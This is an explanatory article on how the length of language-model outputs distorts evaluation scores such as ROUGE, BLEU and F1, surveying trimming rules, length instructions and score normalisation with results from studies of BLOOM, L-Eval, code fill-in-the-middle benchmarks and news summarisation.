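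Elaboration is harder to remove, because the extra text is about the right subject and has no clear starting point. A model asked for one sentence about a council's decision on a bridge may add the cost of the bridge and the history of the dispute. These additions may be accurate and even useful. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skill, includes exchanges that the user is ending. In 81% of the failures on one such pattern and 57% on another, the model added to its answer when it should have stopped.

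Some outputs never end because the model falls into repetition. Li and colleagues show one in which the model works out the date a week before March 5, 1973 and repeatedly writes "minus 7 days, that is March 5, 1973". Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, which makes the end token unlikely. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, found a related pattern in base models, which have only been pretrained. In most of their tests, longer outputs had more predictable tokens on average.

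*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports how often four models reach very high token limits. DeepSeek-8B reached 100,000 tokens in 11.5% of responses, and Nemotron-9B did so in 1.5%. Qwen3-14B reached a limit of 32,768 tokens in 0.8% of responses, and OLMo-3-7B reached 65,000 in 0.2%. Ordinary responses were far shorter, but a response that failed to stop tended to run to whatever limit was set. The average output length of a model that sometimes fails to stop therefore depends heavily on the token cap the evaluator chose.

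Chat-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions and hold conversations, add introductions and comments, such as "Great question!" or an offer to say more. When Cheng and colleagues gave chat models unfinished sentences to complete, the models sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted. An introduction lowers the score of any one output only slightly. If a 20-word summary has ten matches against a 25-word reference, adding an eight-word introduction with one match lowers its F1 from 0.44 to 0.42. But a model that opens every answer this way scores lower across the whole test set, and the drop looks like a small, consistent difference in quality.

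### Base and chat models in recent measurements

Cheng and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each model and task, they generated 10,000 outputs, each capped at 4,000 tokens. Every base model reached the cap on every task, in 0.05% to 4.3% of outputs. The chat versions never reached it in ten of the twelve model and task combinations, and reached it in at most 0.12% of outputs in the other two.

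At 4,000 tokens each, 4.3% of outputs add about 170 tokens to the average length. Because the cap is high, these figures would not include an output that ran 500 tokens past its answer and then stopped.

The base models sometimes stopped too early, as if the prompt were a nearly finished text. When the prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, base Llama wrote only "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" Coding prompts that ended with the symbols that close a block of code often produced no output, so Cheng and colleagues had to remove those symbols. A prompt with no exemplars can look like a finished document, in which case the end token is a reasonable continuation. A few-shot prompt looks like a list with more items to come, which probably makes overruns more common.

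Although the chat versions nearly always stopped, their outputs were generally longer than those of the base versions. The usual explanation is instruction and preference training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers and from ratings of its own answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the models that supply such ratings scored longer answers higher, even when the extra text did not help. A chat model trained this way learns to stop, but at a length the raters favoured, which may be well beyond that of a typical reference.

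Borisov and colleagues measured how far the answers of 76 chat models exceeded the shortest sufficient answer on 304 prompts that need only a very short one. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and other facts. Averaged over the three types of prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median excess was 23 characters, the lowest of all, against 87 for the much newer GPT-5.2. Excess length rose only slightly with release date (a correlation of 0.21 over 57 models). GPT-3.5 Turbo is also preference-trained, so such training need not produce long answers.

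In summarisation, the excess varies by model as well. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) tested chat models without exemplars on four datasets, whose references average 52, 26, 22 and 220 words. Most of the summaries were longer than the references, but Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the reference length on two datasets, and Gemma-7B wrote short summaries on most of them.

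Exemplars change how much models write. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment that gave two chat models exemplars of a chosen length and measured the length of their output.

| Length of exemplar summaries (words) | Llama-2-13b-chat: words written | ROUGE-1 | GPT-4 Turbo: words written | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6.4 | 68.1 | 6.8 | 70.1 |
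| 10 | 9.6 | 76.1 | 10.6 | 75.5 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 73.4 | 14.0 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 70.4 | 16.3 | 67.7 |

Both models followed the length of the exemplars, though they fell short of the longer targets. For the same model and data, changing the exemplar length moved ROUGE-1 by up to 8 points. In a one-exemplar study like that of Maynez and colleagues, the prompt's only evidence about length is one randomly drawn reference. That reference may be much longer or shorter than the one used for scoring, so even a model that stops reliably will often miss the length of the scoring reference.

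## How can outputs be brought to a comparable length before scoring?

An evaluator can truncate an output after the model has written it, or ask for a shorter one in the prompt. Truncation works on any model, including one that doesn't follow instructions, but the evaluator has to guess where the answer ends. Asking for a shorter output leaves the stopping point to the model, but it changes the prompt, and the strongest version of the request tells the model how long the reference is.

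### Rules for cutting an output

The table lists the common trimming rules. The last column shows whether each rule uses the reference, because a rule that does gives a model help that no user could give it.

| Rule | What it removes | What it can damage | What it uses from the references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt generation at a stop string | Everything after the string, and the cost of generating it | The whole answer, if the string comes before it | Nothing |
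| Cut at the first newline | Invented exemplars and comments that start on a new line | Lists, and answers that follow an introduction | Nothing, or the fact that they fit on one line |
| Cut at the first sentence | Most elaboration | Answers that need several sentences | The fact that they have one sentence |
| Cut at a pattern that marks the next exemplar | Text that continues the format of the prompt | Little, but it misses other kinds of excess | Nothing |
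| Cap at the 95th percentile of reference length | The tail of runaway outputs | The ends of long answers | The spread of their lengths |
| Cut to the length of the reference | Every word or line past that length | Correct answers that are longer than the reference | The exact length of each one |

A stop string ends generation, so the evaluator can't see what the model would have written next. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, describes a multiple-choice benchmark whose published code stops generation at a newline. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contains a newline, so generation stopped before the answer. The scorer received empty text, and the model scored 0.0%. Without the stop string, and with the answer extracted afterwards, it scored 85.9% on the same questions. If the evaluators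 had saved the full outputs and truncated them afterwards, they could have corrected the stopping rule without running the model again.

Cutting a saved output at the first newline raises the bridge summary's F1 from 0.54 back to 0.75 if the snow story starts on a new line, but has no effect if the story continues on the same line.

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025), in *Prompting LLMs*, print two translations that are handled badly by cutting the output at the first newline. Llama 3 8B wrote "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation", left a blank line and then translated the sentence into Spanish, so the cut keeps only the introduction. Qwen2 72B translated "Not surprisingly" into German as "surprisingly", left a blank line and then added a more accurate version, so the cut keeps only the mistranslation. That is arguably the right result, because a user who wanted one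 German sentence received two and had to read a comment in English to learn which one to use.

Cutting after the first sentence also removes elaboration later in the same paragraph. It suits XSum and XL-Sum, where each reference is a single sentence, but on CNN/DailyMail it would leave most outputs far shorter than their references. A simple version that looks for a full stop wrongly cuts after "Dr." or "U.S.".

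Maynez and colleagues cut outputs at the double line break, then capped them at the 95th percentile of reference lengths, meaning the length that 95% of references do not exceed. They applied the cap partly because models differ in the maximum length they can generate.

A cap works well when only a few outputs run on. In the earlier invented test set, a model that stops properly has a mean F1 of 0.44, and five runaway outputs in a hundred lower it to 0.43. Suppose the evaluator caps every output at 40 words, and the first 20 excess words contain two more matches. Each runaway output then scores 0.37 instead of 0.13, and the mean returns to 0.44. If every output runs on, the cap raises the mean from 0.13 to 0.37, still 0.07 below what the model would have scored by stopping in time. The few-shot outputs of Maynez and colleagues were still far too long after both cuts.

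Any cap at a fixed position also cuts some answers in the middle of a sentence. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests a method for ending answers early that in practice cut them near a preset position. In a check on 17 prompts, the method shortened eight answers to between 385 and 400 tokens, and seven of them ended mid-sentence. Across the main tests, the answers it changed lost 0.10 to 0.18 of their recall on BERTScore, a metric that compares words by similarity of meaning. The method still met its target for average quality because the average included the answers it hadn't changed.

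### BLOOM before and after trimming

Bawden and Yvon (2023) show in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* how much a simple rule can change a comparison. They tested BLOOM, an open decoder-only model with 176 billion parameters, pretrained on text in 46 languages. Their main prompt gave the source language, the sentence, an equals sign and the name of the target language, and the model had to add the translation.

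In one example, BLOOM had to translate a French sentence about a man who says he designed a Wi-Fi doorbell. It wrote a usable English translation, then continued the pattern of the prompt by adding an equals sign, the word "Spanish" and a Spanish translation. It did the same for German and Italian, until it reached the maximum length.

Bawden and Yvon therefore discarded everything after a newline, or after an equals sign followed by some text and a colon. This rule does not use the references. They applied it to BLOOM and to the models they compared with BLOOM, including mT0, a multilingual model fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts. The table gives BLEU scores with one exemplar on three test sets: news from the 2014 WMT translation contest; DiaBLa, a set of written chats between English and French speakers; and Flores-101, a set of sentences available in 101 languages.

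| Test set and direction | BLOOM, full output | BLOOM, trimmed | mT0, full output | mT0, trimmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT, English to French | 27.8 | 36.3 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| WMT, French to English | 34.6 | 38.2 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| DiaBLa, English to French | 5.7 | 37.6 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| DiaBLa, French to English | 12.1 | 41.4 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| Flores-101, English to French | 45.0 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
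| Flores-101, French to English | 45.6 | 47.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

On DiaBLa, trimming reverses the ranking of BLOOM and mT0 in both translation directions. From French to English, BLOOM goes from less than half of mT0's score to about one and a half times as much. Extra text that matches nothing lowers BLEU roughly in proportion to the added length, so the gap between BLOOM's trimmed score of 41.4 and its untrimmed score of 12.1 is about what we would expect if its outputs were three times as long as the translations. mT0's scores barely change because it stops by itself.

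Trimming reverses the ranking only on DiaBLa. BLOOM already led on WMT before trimming, and mT0 leads on Flores-101 with or without it. Part of BLOOM's lead on DiaBLa comes from using a single exemplar, which made mT0 worse. With no exemplar, mT0 scored 34.9 from French to English after trimming, so BLOOM's lead over mT0's better result is 6.5 points instead of 14.

COMET, a trained model that rates translations, supports BLEU's ranking after trimming. For French-to-English translation on DiaBLa with one exemplar, COMET scored BLOOM above mT0 even on the full outputs, 0.614 against 0.365, and trimming raised BLOOM's score to 0.758. BLEU scored BLOOM above mT0 only after trimming.

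Trimming also changes conclusions about prompts. DiaBLa contains both translation directions, and Bawden and Yvon picked exemplars without regard to direction, so a French-to-English prompt could contain an English-to-French example. In a further experiment, they used the previous line of the dialogue as the exemplar. BLOOM scored 20.7 on the full outputs when the exemplar's direction matched the task and 8.6 when it was the opposite. After trimming, these scores were 42.1 and 41.2. The exemplar's direction therefore mostly affects whether BLOOM stops after the translation, and has little effect on the quality of the translation itself.

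In another test, translating Bengali to English, the exemplar did affect quality. BLEU was 29.9 before and after trimming with a Bengali-to-English exemplar, and rose from 8.4 to 28.0 with a French-to-Arabic one. Trimming removed most of the difference in BLEU, but the COMET scores of the trimmed outputs still differed considerably, at 0.444 and 0.322 respectively.

On WMT with one exemplar, BLOOM's trimmed English translations were within one character of the reference length on average. A trimming rule that uses no reference can therefore bring outputs very close to the reference length when the model translates properly and the excess has a recognisable form.

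The first of the rule's three weaknesses is that its effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Bawden and Yvon tried seven prompts with no exemplars and averaged the results over five sizes of BLOOM. From French to English, the prompt asking what the English version "should say" had the best BLEU score on the full outputs, 17.1, while the prompt with the equals sign scored 11.8. After trimming, the equals-sign prompt was best, with 25.6 against 22.2. It probably gained most because the pattern in the rule comes from its format. An evaluator who compares prompts under a single rule may be measuring how well the rule fits each prompt.

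The rule also misses excess text that lacks the expected marker. In an example from Bawden and Yvon, BLOOM translated a French passage about tigers and other big cats that can roar, then continued in French, without a line break, with facts about where tigers live and how fast they run. Neither half of the rule matches this continuation as printed.

Trimming cannot correct an answer that is wrong from the start. When BLOOM translated from English to Hindi without an exemplar, 509 of 2,507 trimmed outputs were not in Hindi, and most of those were in English. With one exemplar, the number fell to 76.

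### Cutting to the length of the reference

The most direct way to equalise length is to cut each output to the length of its own reference, as Bai and colleagues did with their essay continuations. If the cut leaves exactly r words, the length of the reference, then ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 all equal M / r, the share of the output's first r words that match the reference.

Cutting outputs to the reference length shortens only those that exceed it. Suppose the reference has 25 words, and a fine-tuned model writes 20 words with 10 matches, for an F1 of 0.44. A few-shot model writes 60 words, with 9 matches in the first 20 words and 12 in the first 25. The few-shot model scores 0.48 and beats the fine-tuned model if its output is cut to the reference length, but scores 0.40 and loses if it is cut to 20 words, the length of the fine-tuned output. Fine-tuned outputs are often shorter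 than their references, so cutting to the reference length can leave the few-shot model with a small length advantage.

Truncation can also remove the main point. A 60-word output is organised for its full length, so the key fact may come in the second sentence and be cut. Truncating both outputs to the same length makes the scored texts equally long, but it can still penalise the model that wrote more.

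The best evidence about this rule comes from code completion, where lines make the cuts easy to define. In a "fill-in-the-middle" task, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing part. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 such gaps from public code, with every training answer ending exactly where the gap ended. They scored each model's full output, then only as many of its first lines as the reference contained, which they describe as giving the model a perfect "length oracle".

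The table shows exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the reference apart from spacing, on 1,950 gaps in seven programming languages.

| Model | Full output | Cut to the reference's line count | Gain from the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, before fine-tuning | 45.7 | 52.0 | 6.3 |
| 3B, after fine-tuning | 58.5 | 59.2 | 0.7 |
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 42.8 | 48.8 | 6.0 |
| 7B, after fine-tuning | 61.4 | 61.8 | 0.4 |

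The rise in score when outputs are cut measures how often a model wrote the right code and then failed to stop. For the 7B model, fine-tuning improves the score by 18.6 points on full outputs and by 13.0 on cut outputs, so about 30% of the improvement comes from learning to stop and the rest from writing better code. For the 3B model, learning to stop accounts for about 44%.

The gain from the cut understates the number of overruns, because an output whose first lines are wrong fails with or without it. The cut also leaves any extra text on the last line it keeps, so a model that writes too much within a line still fails.

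On another test, which asks for whole blocks of code, the cut reverses the ranking of the 7B models. The original model scores 12.4 on full outputs and 30.1 after the cut, while the fine-tuned one scores 26.3 either way. The original model produces more of the right code but rarely stops in the right place. The full-output score is closer to what a programmer would experience, because a code editor has no reference to cut the output to. The cut score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model learned in pretraining.

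Comparing scores before and after the cut can also reveal side effects of training. Erfanian and colleagues trained other versions with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On most of the additional tests, the cut raised the DPO versions' scores by 3 to 12 points, compared with 1 point or less for the ordinary fine-tuned versions. The DPO versions had therefore kept or acquired a tendency to write past the gap.

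But cutting an output to the reference's length can harm a correct answer. *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) gives the example of a function that counts even and odd digits, with one line missing. The reference is a single line that starts a loop. The paper's fine-tuned model wrote five lines that handle negative numbers before starting the loop, and the program works. The benchmark's standard rule keeps only the first of these lines, which is half of a condition, so the program breaks.

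They scored models by running the completed program against tests, so an answer could be correct without matching the reference. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The chat version is the one its developers released, and the fine-tuned version is the base model after training on about a million fill-in-the-middle examples.

| Type of gap | Rule | Chat model, full output | Chat model, trimmed | Fine-tuned, full output | Fine-tuned, trimmed |
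| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line | Keep one line | 74.7 | 77.0 | 93.9 | 89.7 |
| Several lines | Keep as many lines as the reference | 47.7 | 56.9 | 75.3 | 66.8 |
| Random stretch of code | Remove text that repeats the code around the gap | 5.9 | 22.7 | 36.6 | 47.9 |

The line-count rules apply to every model, but they help the one that overruns and harm the one that stops correctly. On gaps of several lines, the fine-tuned model's lead falls from 27.6 points on full outputs to 9.9 after trimming.

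Cutting the outputs does more damage here than in the study by Erfanian and colleagues because the scoring differs. Exact match rejects a valid five-line answer even before the cut, so the cut cannot make it fail. ROUGE falls between the two scoring methods because it gives a longer correct answer partial credit, which the cut may raise or lower.

Removing repeated text helps both models on random stretches of code. The rule deletes any text at either end of the output that overlaps with the code in the prompt, so it needs no reference. Ahmad and colleagues recommend it and advise against the line-count rules for models that have learned to stop.

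*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) describes a rule that truncates outputs based on the structure of the code instead of its length. For a missing block, the evaluator repeatedly removes the last line of the output until what remains is a complete block and the surrounding program keeps its original structure. This rule accepts a valid expression that spans several lines, which a one-line cut would reject. Ordinary prose has no equally strict structure, so the nearest equivalent for a summary is to cut at the end of a sentence.

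*Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) objects to trimming in general because each rule relies on assumptions about one dataset, such as that the answer is a single line, which don't hold when a programmer leaves a gap of any size. Scores drop sharply without the rules, so the rules hide a model's inability to end at the right place. This is a good argument against reporting only trimmed scores, but a weaker one against trimming few-shot summaries, because a user could easily discard an invented second article and would still want to know whether the summary was good.

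### Asking for the answer alone

Javorský and colleagues found a simple alternative to trimming: ending the prompt with an instruction to output only the translation. They tested eight open models on translation from English into German, French and Spanish, with five exemplars in the prompt. Most models added explanations or placed the translation inside a longer reply. The researchers then added the instruction and counted how many outputs still continued after a newline.

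| Model | Outputs with a newline, no instruction | Outputs with a newline, with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) | 100% | 0–2% |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 99–100% | 0–3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29–38% | 15–20% |
| Mistral 7B | 9–19% | 1–3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 5–12% | 1–3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |

(The ranges cover the three target languages and, for Gemma and Llama, two model sizes.)

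The instruction reveals nothing about the reference, and it nearly eliminates the excess for six of the seven models that had any. The exception is Mixtral, which would be at a disadvantage if an evaluator relied on the instruction alone. Javorský and colleagues kept the instruction in all later experiments and still discarded anything after a newline. Using both is sensible because cutting at a newline is risky when a model introduces its translation, and the instruction makes such introductions less likely.

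The table gives newline counts, which would not reveal a comment on the same line as the translation. The method also requires a model that follows instructions. A base model that continues the pattern of its prompt may imitate the instruction instead of following it.

### Asking for a particular length

An instruction to give only the answer leaves the answer's length open. The same study also tested explicit length requests for dubbing, where a translation must be within 10% of the source sentence's length in characters. German translations are usually longer than their English sources, so the researchers wanted to find out what would shorten them.

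The exemplars came from several pools. One contained random translations, another only translations of almost exactly the same length as the source, and a "tiny" pool contained the 50 shortest relative to their sources, averaging 68% of the source length. Each pool was combined with either an ordinary translation prompt or one that asked for the kind of length the exemplars showed.

With random exemplars and the ordinary prompt, Llama 3 70B wrote German translations 1.15 times as long as the English sources. Equal-length exemplars with an instruction to match the source length exactly lowered this ratio only to 1.13. Tiny exemplars lowered it to 1.12 without a matching instruction and to 0.91 with an instruction to write a shorter translation. The Gemma models responded in the same way, but Mixtral's ratio fell only from about 1.41 to 1.27.

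Exemplars alone therefore had little effect on length here, although the two chat models in the summarisation experiment followed the length of their exemplars closely. The likely reason is that the source sentence largely determines the length of a translation, whereas a summary of the same article can have almost any length. In either case, an evaluator has to measure the length of the outputs rather than assume that the model wrote the length requested.

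Generating several outputs and choosing one of the right length works better than generating only one. In the final test on translation into German, Gemma 2 27B met the 10% limit for 43.5% of sentences with one attempt each, and for 68.5% with ten. The researchers kept only the attempts within the limit, if there were any, and used a reference-free quality-estimation model to choose among them. BLEU rose from 19.0 to 21.9. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing the best of several translations, so an evaluation that gives one model ten attempts should give the others ten.

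### Stating the length of the reference

*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives each model the reference's word count. The benchmark tests models on long documents, with summaries and questions about papers, novels, meetings and contracts. For example, the evaluators added "We need a 50-word summary" to the request "Please summarize the opinions of the professor" because the reference was 50 words long.

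The table shows results for questions that people typed into Google, which the model answers from a long Wikipedia article. F1 is calculated on single words, on a scale of 0 to 100. For the win rate, GPT-4 served as an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of others. It compared each answer with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | F1, no length given | F1, length given | Win rate, no length given | Win rate, length given |
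| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-100k | 9.84 | 57.76 | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| ChatGLM2-32k | 31.45 | 37.94 | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 8.29 | 35.43 | 39.0% | 41.1% |
| LongChat-7b-16k | 8.83 | 20.21 | 32.3% | 35.0% |

When the models were not told how long their answers should be, ChatGLM2 scored more than three times as high as Claude-100k on F1, although GPT-4 judged Claude's answers much better. ChatGLM2's answers were close to the reference length, while Claude's were far longer. When the models were told the length, Claude's average length almost exactly matched that of the references and its F1 rose by 48 points, which put it first on both F1 and GPT-4's judgement.

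The win rate did not rise with F1, so the 48-point gain can't reflect an improvement of anything like that size in Claude's answers. The small fall in the win rate is harder to interpret. GPT-4 judged the answers against the reference, without the long source document, and was instructed to give no credit for details missing from the reference. LLM judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so shortening Claude's answers may have removed an undeserved advantage. It may also have removed useful detail.

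The effect on summaries was much smaller. Claude's ROUGE-L rose from 15.4 to 18.6 for hotel reviews and from 14.0 to 18.1 for meetings. Its win rate on the hotel reviews also rose, from 45.7% to 61.4%. Stating the length did not always work. LongChat's average excess length on the meeting questions grew by three-quarters, and ChatGLM2's ROUGE-L on hotel reviews fell from 17.6 to 16.6.

An and colleagues then checked whether the instruction brings automatic scores closer to human judgement. Three annotators, all doctoral students who study such models, graded seven models' answers to 85 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, with and without the instruction. The researchers compared the automatic and human rankings of the models using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. They report that the instruction raised the correlation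 between ROUGE-L and the human scores from 0.5 to 0.8, and that, with the instruction, win rates judged by GPT-4 ranked the models exactly as the annotators did.

The average scores in their appendix suggest a smaller improvement for ROUGE-L. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, ROUGE-L ranks three differently from the annotators without the instruction (a correlation of 0.71) and two with it (0.81). Single-word F1 improves more, from five pairs ranked differently (0.52) to two (0.81). These improvements are modest evidence, since they amount to one to three pairs among seven models. Even with the instruction, both scores rank GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude-100k, which the annotators rated clearly higher.

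### Does a length instruction change the task?

One objection to stating the reference's length is that it gives the model information about the answer. A request for one word rules out an explanation, and a request for 40 words suggests that the answer has several parts. A user who needs the answer would not know its length in advance.

The instruction also gives a model more information than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning teaches it the typical lengths but not the length of each test reference. Suppose half of the references have 15 words and half have 35, and the input doesn't show which are which. A model that always writes 25 words can reach an F1 of at most 0.75 on the short ones and 0.83 on the long ones, or 0.79 on average. A model given each length can reach 1. Real scores are well below these limits, so the practical advantage is smaller, but only the model that receives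 the instruction has it.

In a comparison with fine-tuned models, it would be fairer to give the few-shot model the same target length for every input, set to the average length of the training references, which the fine-tuned models also saw. This would correct a general tendency to write too much, but the few-shot model would still have to work out which inputs need a longer answer.

The other part of the objection is that the model is now doing a different task, and its score reflects how well it counts words as well as how well it summarises or answers. An and colleagues respond that a user can easily fix an unwanted length by asking for a different one, so a benchmark should concentrate on whether the content is accurate. That is reasonable for a model such as Claude-100k, which followed the length instruction closely, but less convincing for LongChat, whose score still depended partly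 on its failure to follow it.

Human annotators gave all seven models higher grades with the length instruction, by 0.37 to 1.10 points on the five-point scale. Claude-100k received the top grade 29 times out of 255 without the instruction and 120 times with it. Excessive length was only a minor fault under the annotators' guidelines, so the answers probably improved in other ways too, perhaps because a stated length kept the models closer to the question.

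If so, the low overlap scores of the long answers were partly deserved, and the instruction improved the answers as well as removing a flaw in the measurement. A researcher who reports only the scores with the instruction is showing how the models perform with a better prompt. Those scores can differ considerably from what the same models would earn with the prompt that people actually use.

The length instruction hardly changed the annotators' ranking, in which only the two weakest models swapped places, but it did change the gaps between models. Claude-100k led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.08 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it. The change of task may therefore matter little to a researcher who needs only the order of a few models, but the size of a gap measured with a length instruction is a poor guide to its size without one.

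## How can the score itself be corrected for length?

An evaluator can also leave the outputs unchanged and adjust their scores. Maynez and colleagues meant this kind of correction when they called for length normalisation in few-shot comparisons. "Length normalisation" also has another meaning in the field, which is easy to confuse with this one.

### Another calculation with the same name

A language model gives every output a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of this product is a sum of negative numbers, so it falls with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a log-probability of −6.9, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have a lower one, −10.2, although each token is more probable. A system that picks the most probable of several candidate texts therefore tends to pick a short one. *A New Approach to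 Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021) describes the usual remedy, dividing the log-probability by the output's length raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the average per token, which is −0.69 for the shorter text and −0.51 for the longer one, so the longer text scores higher.

This calculation uses no reference text. It can change which output a system writes, but it does not change the ROUGE score of a given output, so a paper that mentions length normalisation may not have corrected its ROUGE scores.

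Dividing by length is also a poor correction for log-probabilities. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's apparent uncertainty changes with output length in translation, one-sentence news summaries and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked less certain when uncertainty was based on the whole sequence's probability, but more certain when it was averaged per token. Dividing by length had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

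Their own method fits a straight line to uncertainty against length and keeps only the residual, the part the line doesn't predict. For translation they stop there, because quality hardly varied with length. Longer news summaries were slightly better and longer mathematical solutions were more often wrong, so for those tasks they fit a second line to quality against length and add that trend back. The corrected score then keeps the part of the length effect that reflects quality. Corrections to ROUGE also have to avoid removing that part.

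### Why dividing ROUGE by length fails

Dividing a score by length is fair only if the score grows in proportion to length. Sun and colleagues rejected this correction because F1 rises steeply with length at first and then declines. Their random sentences scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85 words. Dividing by length gives 0.0057 and 0.0035 per word, which would make the same random method look 64% better at the shorter length.

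Dividing F1 by output length also favours short outputs. At a constant match rate p, an output of c words has an F1 of 2pc / (c + r) against a reference of r words. Dividing by c leaves 2p / (c + r), which falls with every added word. For example, the one-word output "the" has an F1 of 2/56 against a 55-word reference that contains it, or 0.036 per word. A perfect copy of the reference has an F1 of 1, or 0.018 per word, about half as much.

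### Dividing by the score of random sentences

Sun and colleagues divide a system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences with the same average length. The random system picks whole sentences from the article, without repeats, up to a word limit. They average ten runs at each limit and interpolate between the two nearest lengths. A normalised score of 1.35 means the system scores 35% higher than random sentences of equal length.

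For the first three sentences of the article, which average 85 words, the calculation is 0.401 / 0.296, or about 1.35. For a neural system that extracts sentences and then compresses them to 43 words on average, it is 0.362 / 0.245, or about 1.48. Sun and colleagues report 1.351 and 1.473, and the differences come from rounding. The table shows eight of their 16 systems, with each system's rank among the 16 in brackets.

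| System | Words | F1 | Random F1 | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 (1) | 0.272 | 1.517 (2) |
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 (2) | 0.266 | 1.541 (1) |
| Neural extracts | 82 | 0.409 (3) | 0.296 | 1.384 (6) |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 (4) | 0.296 | 1.351 (11) |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 (5) | 0.280 | 1.403 (5) |
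| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 (12) | 0.288 | 1.259 (15) |
| Neural extracts, compressed | 43 | 0.362 (14) | 0.245 | 1.473 (3) |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 (15) | 0.259 | 1.331 (13) |

After normalisation, the compressed extracts rise from 14th to third and the first-three-sentences baseline falls from fourth to 11th. Compression seems to make the extracts much worse on plain F1, which drops from 0.409 to 0.362, but it improves their normalised score. Many neural summarisers had scored below the first-three-sentences baseline, partly because of its length. Pointer-Generator with coverage, for example, scores below it on F1 but above it after normalisation.

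The method lowers the rank correlation between score and length from 0.50 to 0.21, so it reduces the influence of length but doesn't remove it. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues repeat the calculation with random text cut to the exact length, and the correlation becomes −0.12. The score of the compressed extracts then falls from 1.473 to 1.413, while that of the first three sentences falls only from 1.351 to 1.342. The two highest-ranked systems, both bottom-up, swap places. The choice of random baseline can therefore produce differences of a few hundredths in the normalised score.

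Dividing by the random score also favours short outputs, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because the random baseline is weaker at short lengths. At 43 words against a 55-word reference, the highest possible F1 is 0.88, which is 3.6 times the random score. At 85 words it is 0.79, or 2.7 times the random score. Subtracting the random score would be just as defensible. With their figures, subtraction leaves the top three systems in the same order but puts the first three sentences seventh instead of 11th. The rise of the compressed extracts is therefore fairly robust, but how far the first three sentences fall depends on which correction is used.

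Human ratings have the same problem. In the pilot study by Sun and colleagues, crowd workers also rated summaries of 60 news articles by six systems. A system's average rating for informativeness had a correlation of 0.96 with the average length of its summaries. Ratings also rose as the workers saw more of an article's opening sentences, which gave Sun and colleagues a baseline for normalising the human scores too.

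After that normalisation, the ranking for informativeness almost reverses. The first three sentences drop from best to second worst, and a system that writes 31 words on average rises from last to first. These normalised ratings are only a demonstration, though. The first three sentences should score about 1, because the baseline also consists of opening sentences of equal length, but they score 0.67. The workers rated the baseline in a separate experiment, where they also saw the reference, and they evidently used the scale differently. The baseline also starts at 38 words, so the value for the 31-word system is extrapolated.

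### Penalties and length brackets

BLEU penalises outputs that are too short, and a similar penalty could apply to outputs that are too long. Sun and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because it treats the reference length as ideal. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, accepted that assumption for a human-scored measure. Annotators check which facts from the reference appear in a summary, and the share they find is a form of recall, so longer summaries have an advantage. When a summary is longer than its reference, the researchers multiply this share by

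e^((1 − k) / α)

where k is the length ratio and α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α so that the final score no longer correlated with length. Two CNN/DailyMail systems, GSum and CTRLSum, contained almost the same share of the facts, 44.5% and 44.6%. GSum used 78 words on average and CTRLSum 71, and after the penalty they score 34.9 and 36.1.

Tuning a penalty until the correlation with length disappears is safe only if length and quality are unrelated across the systems. If the systems that write more also choose better content, the penalty removes part of their lead.

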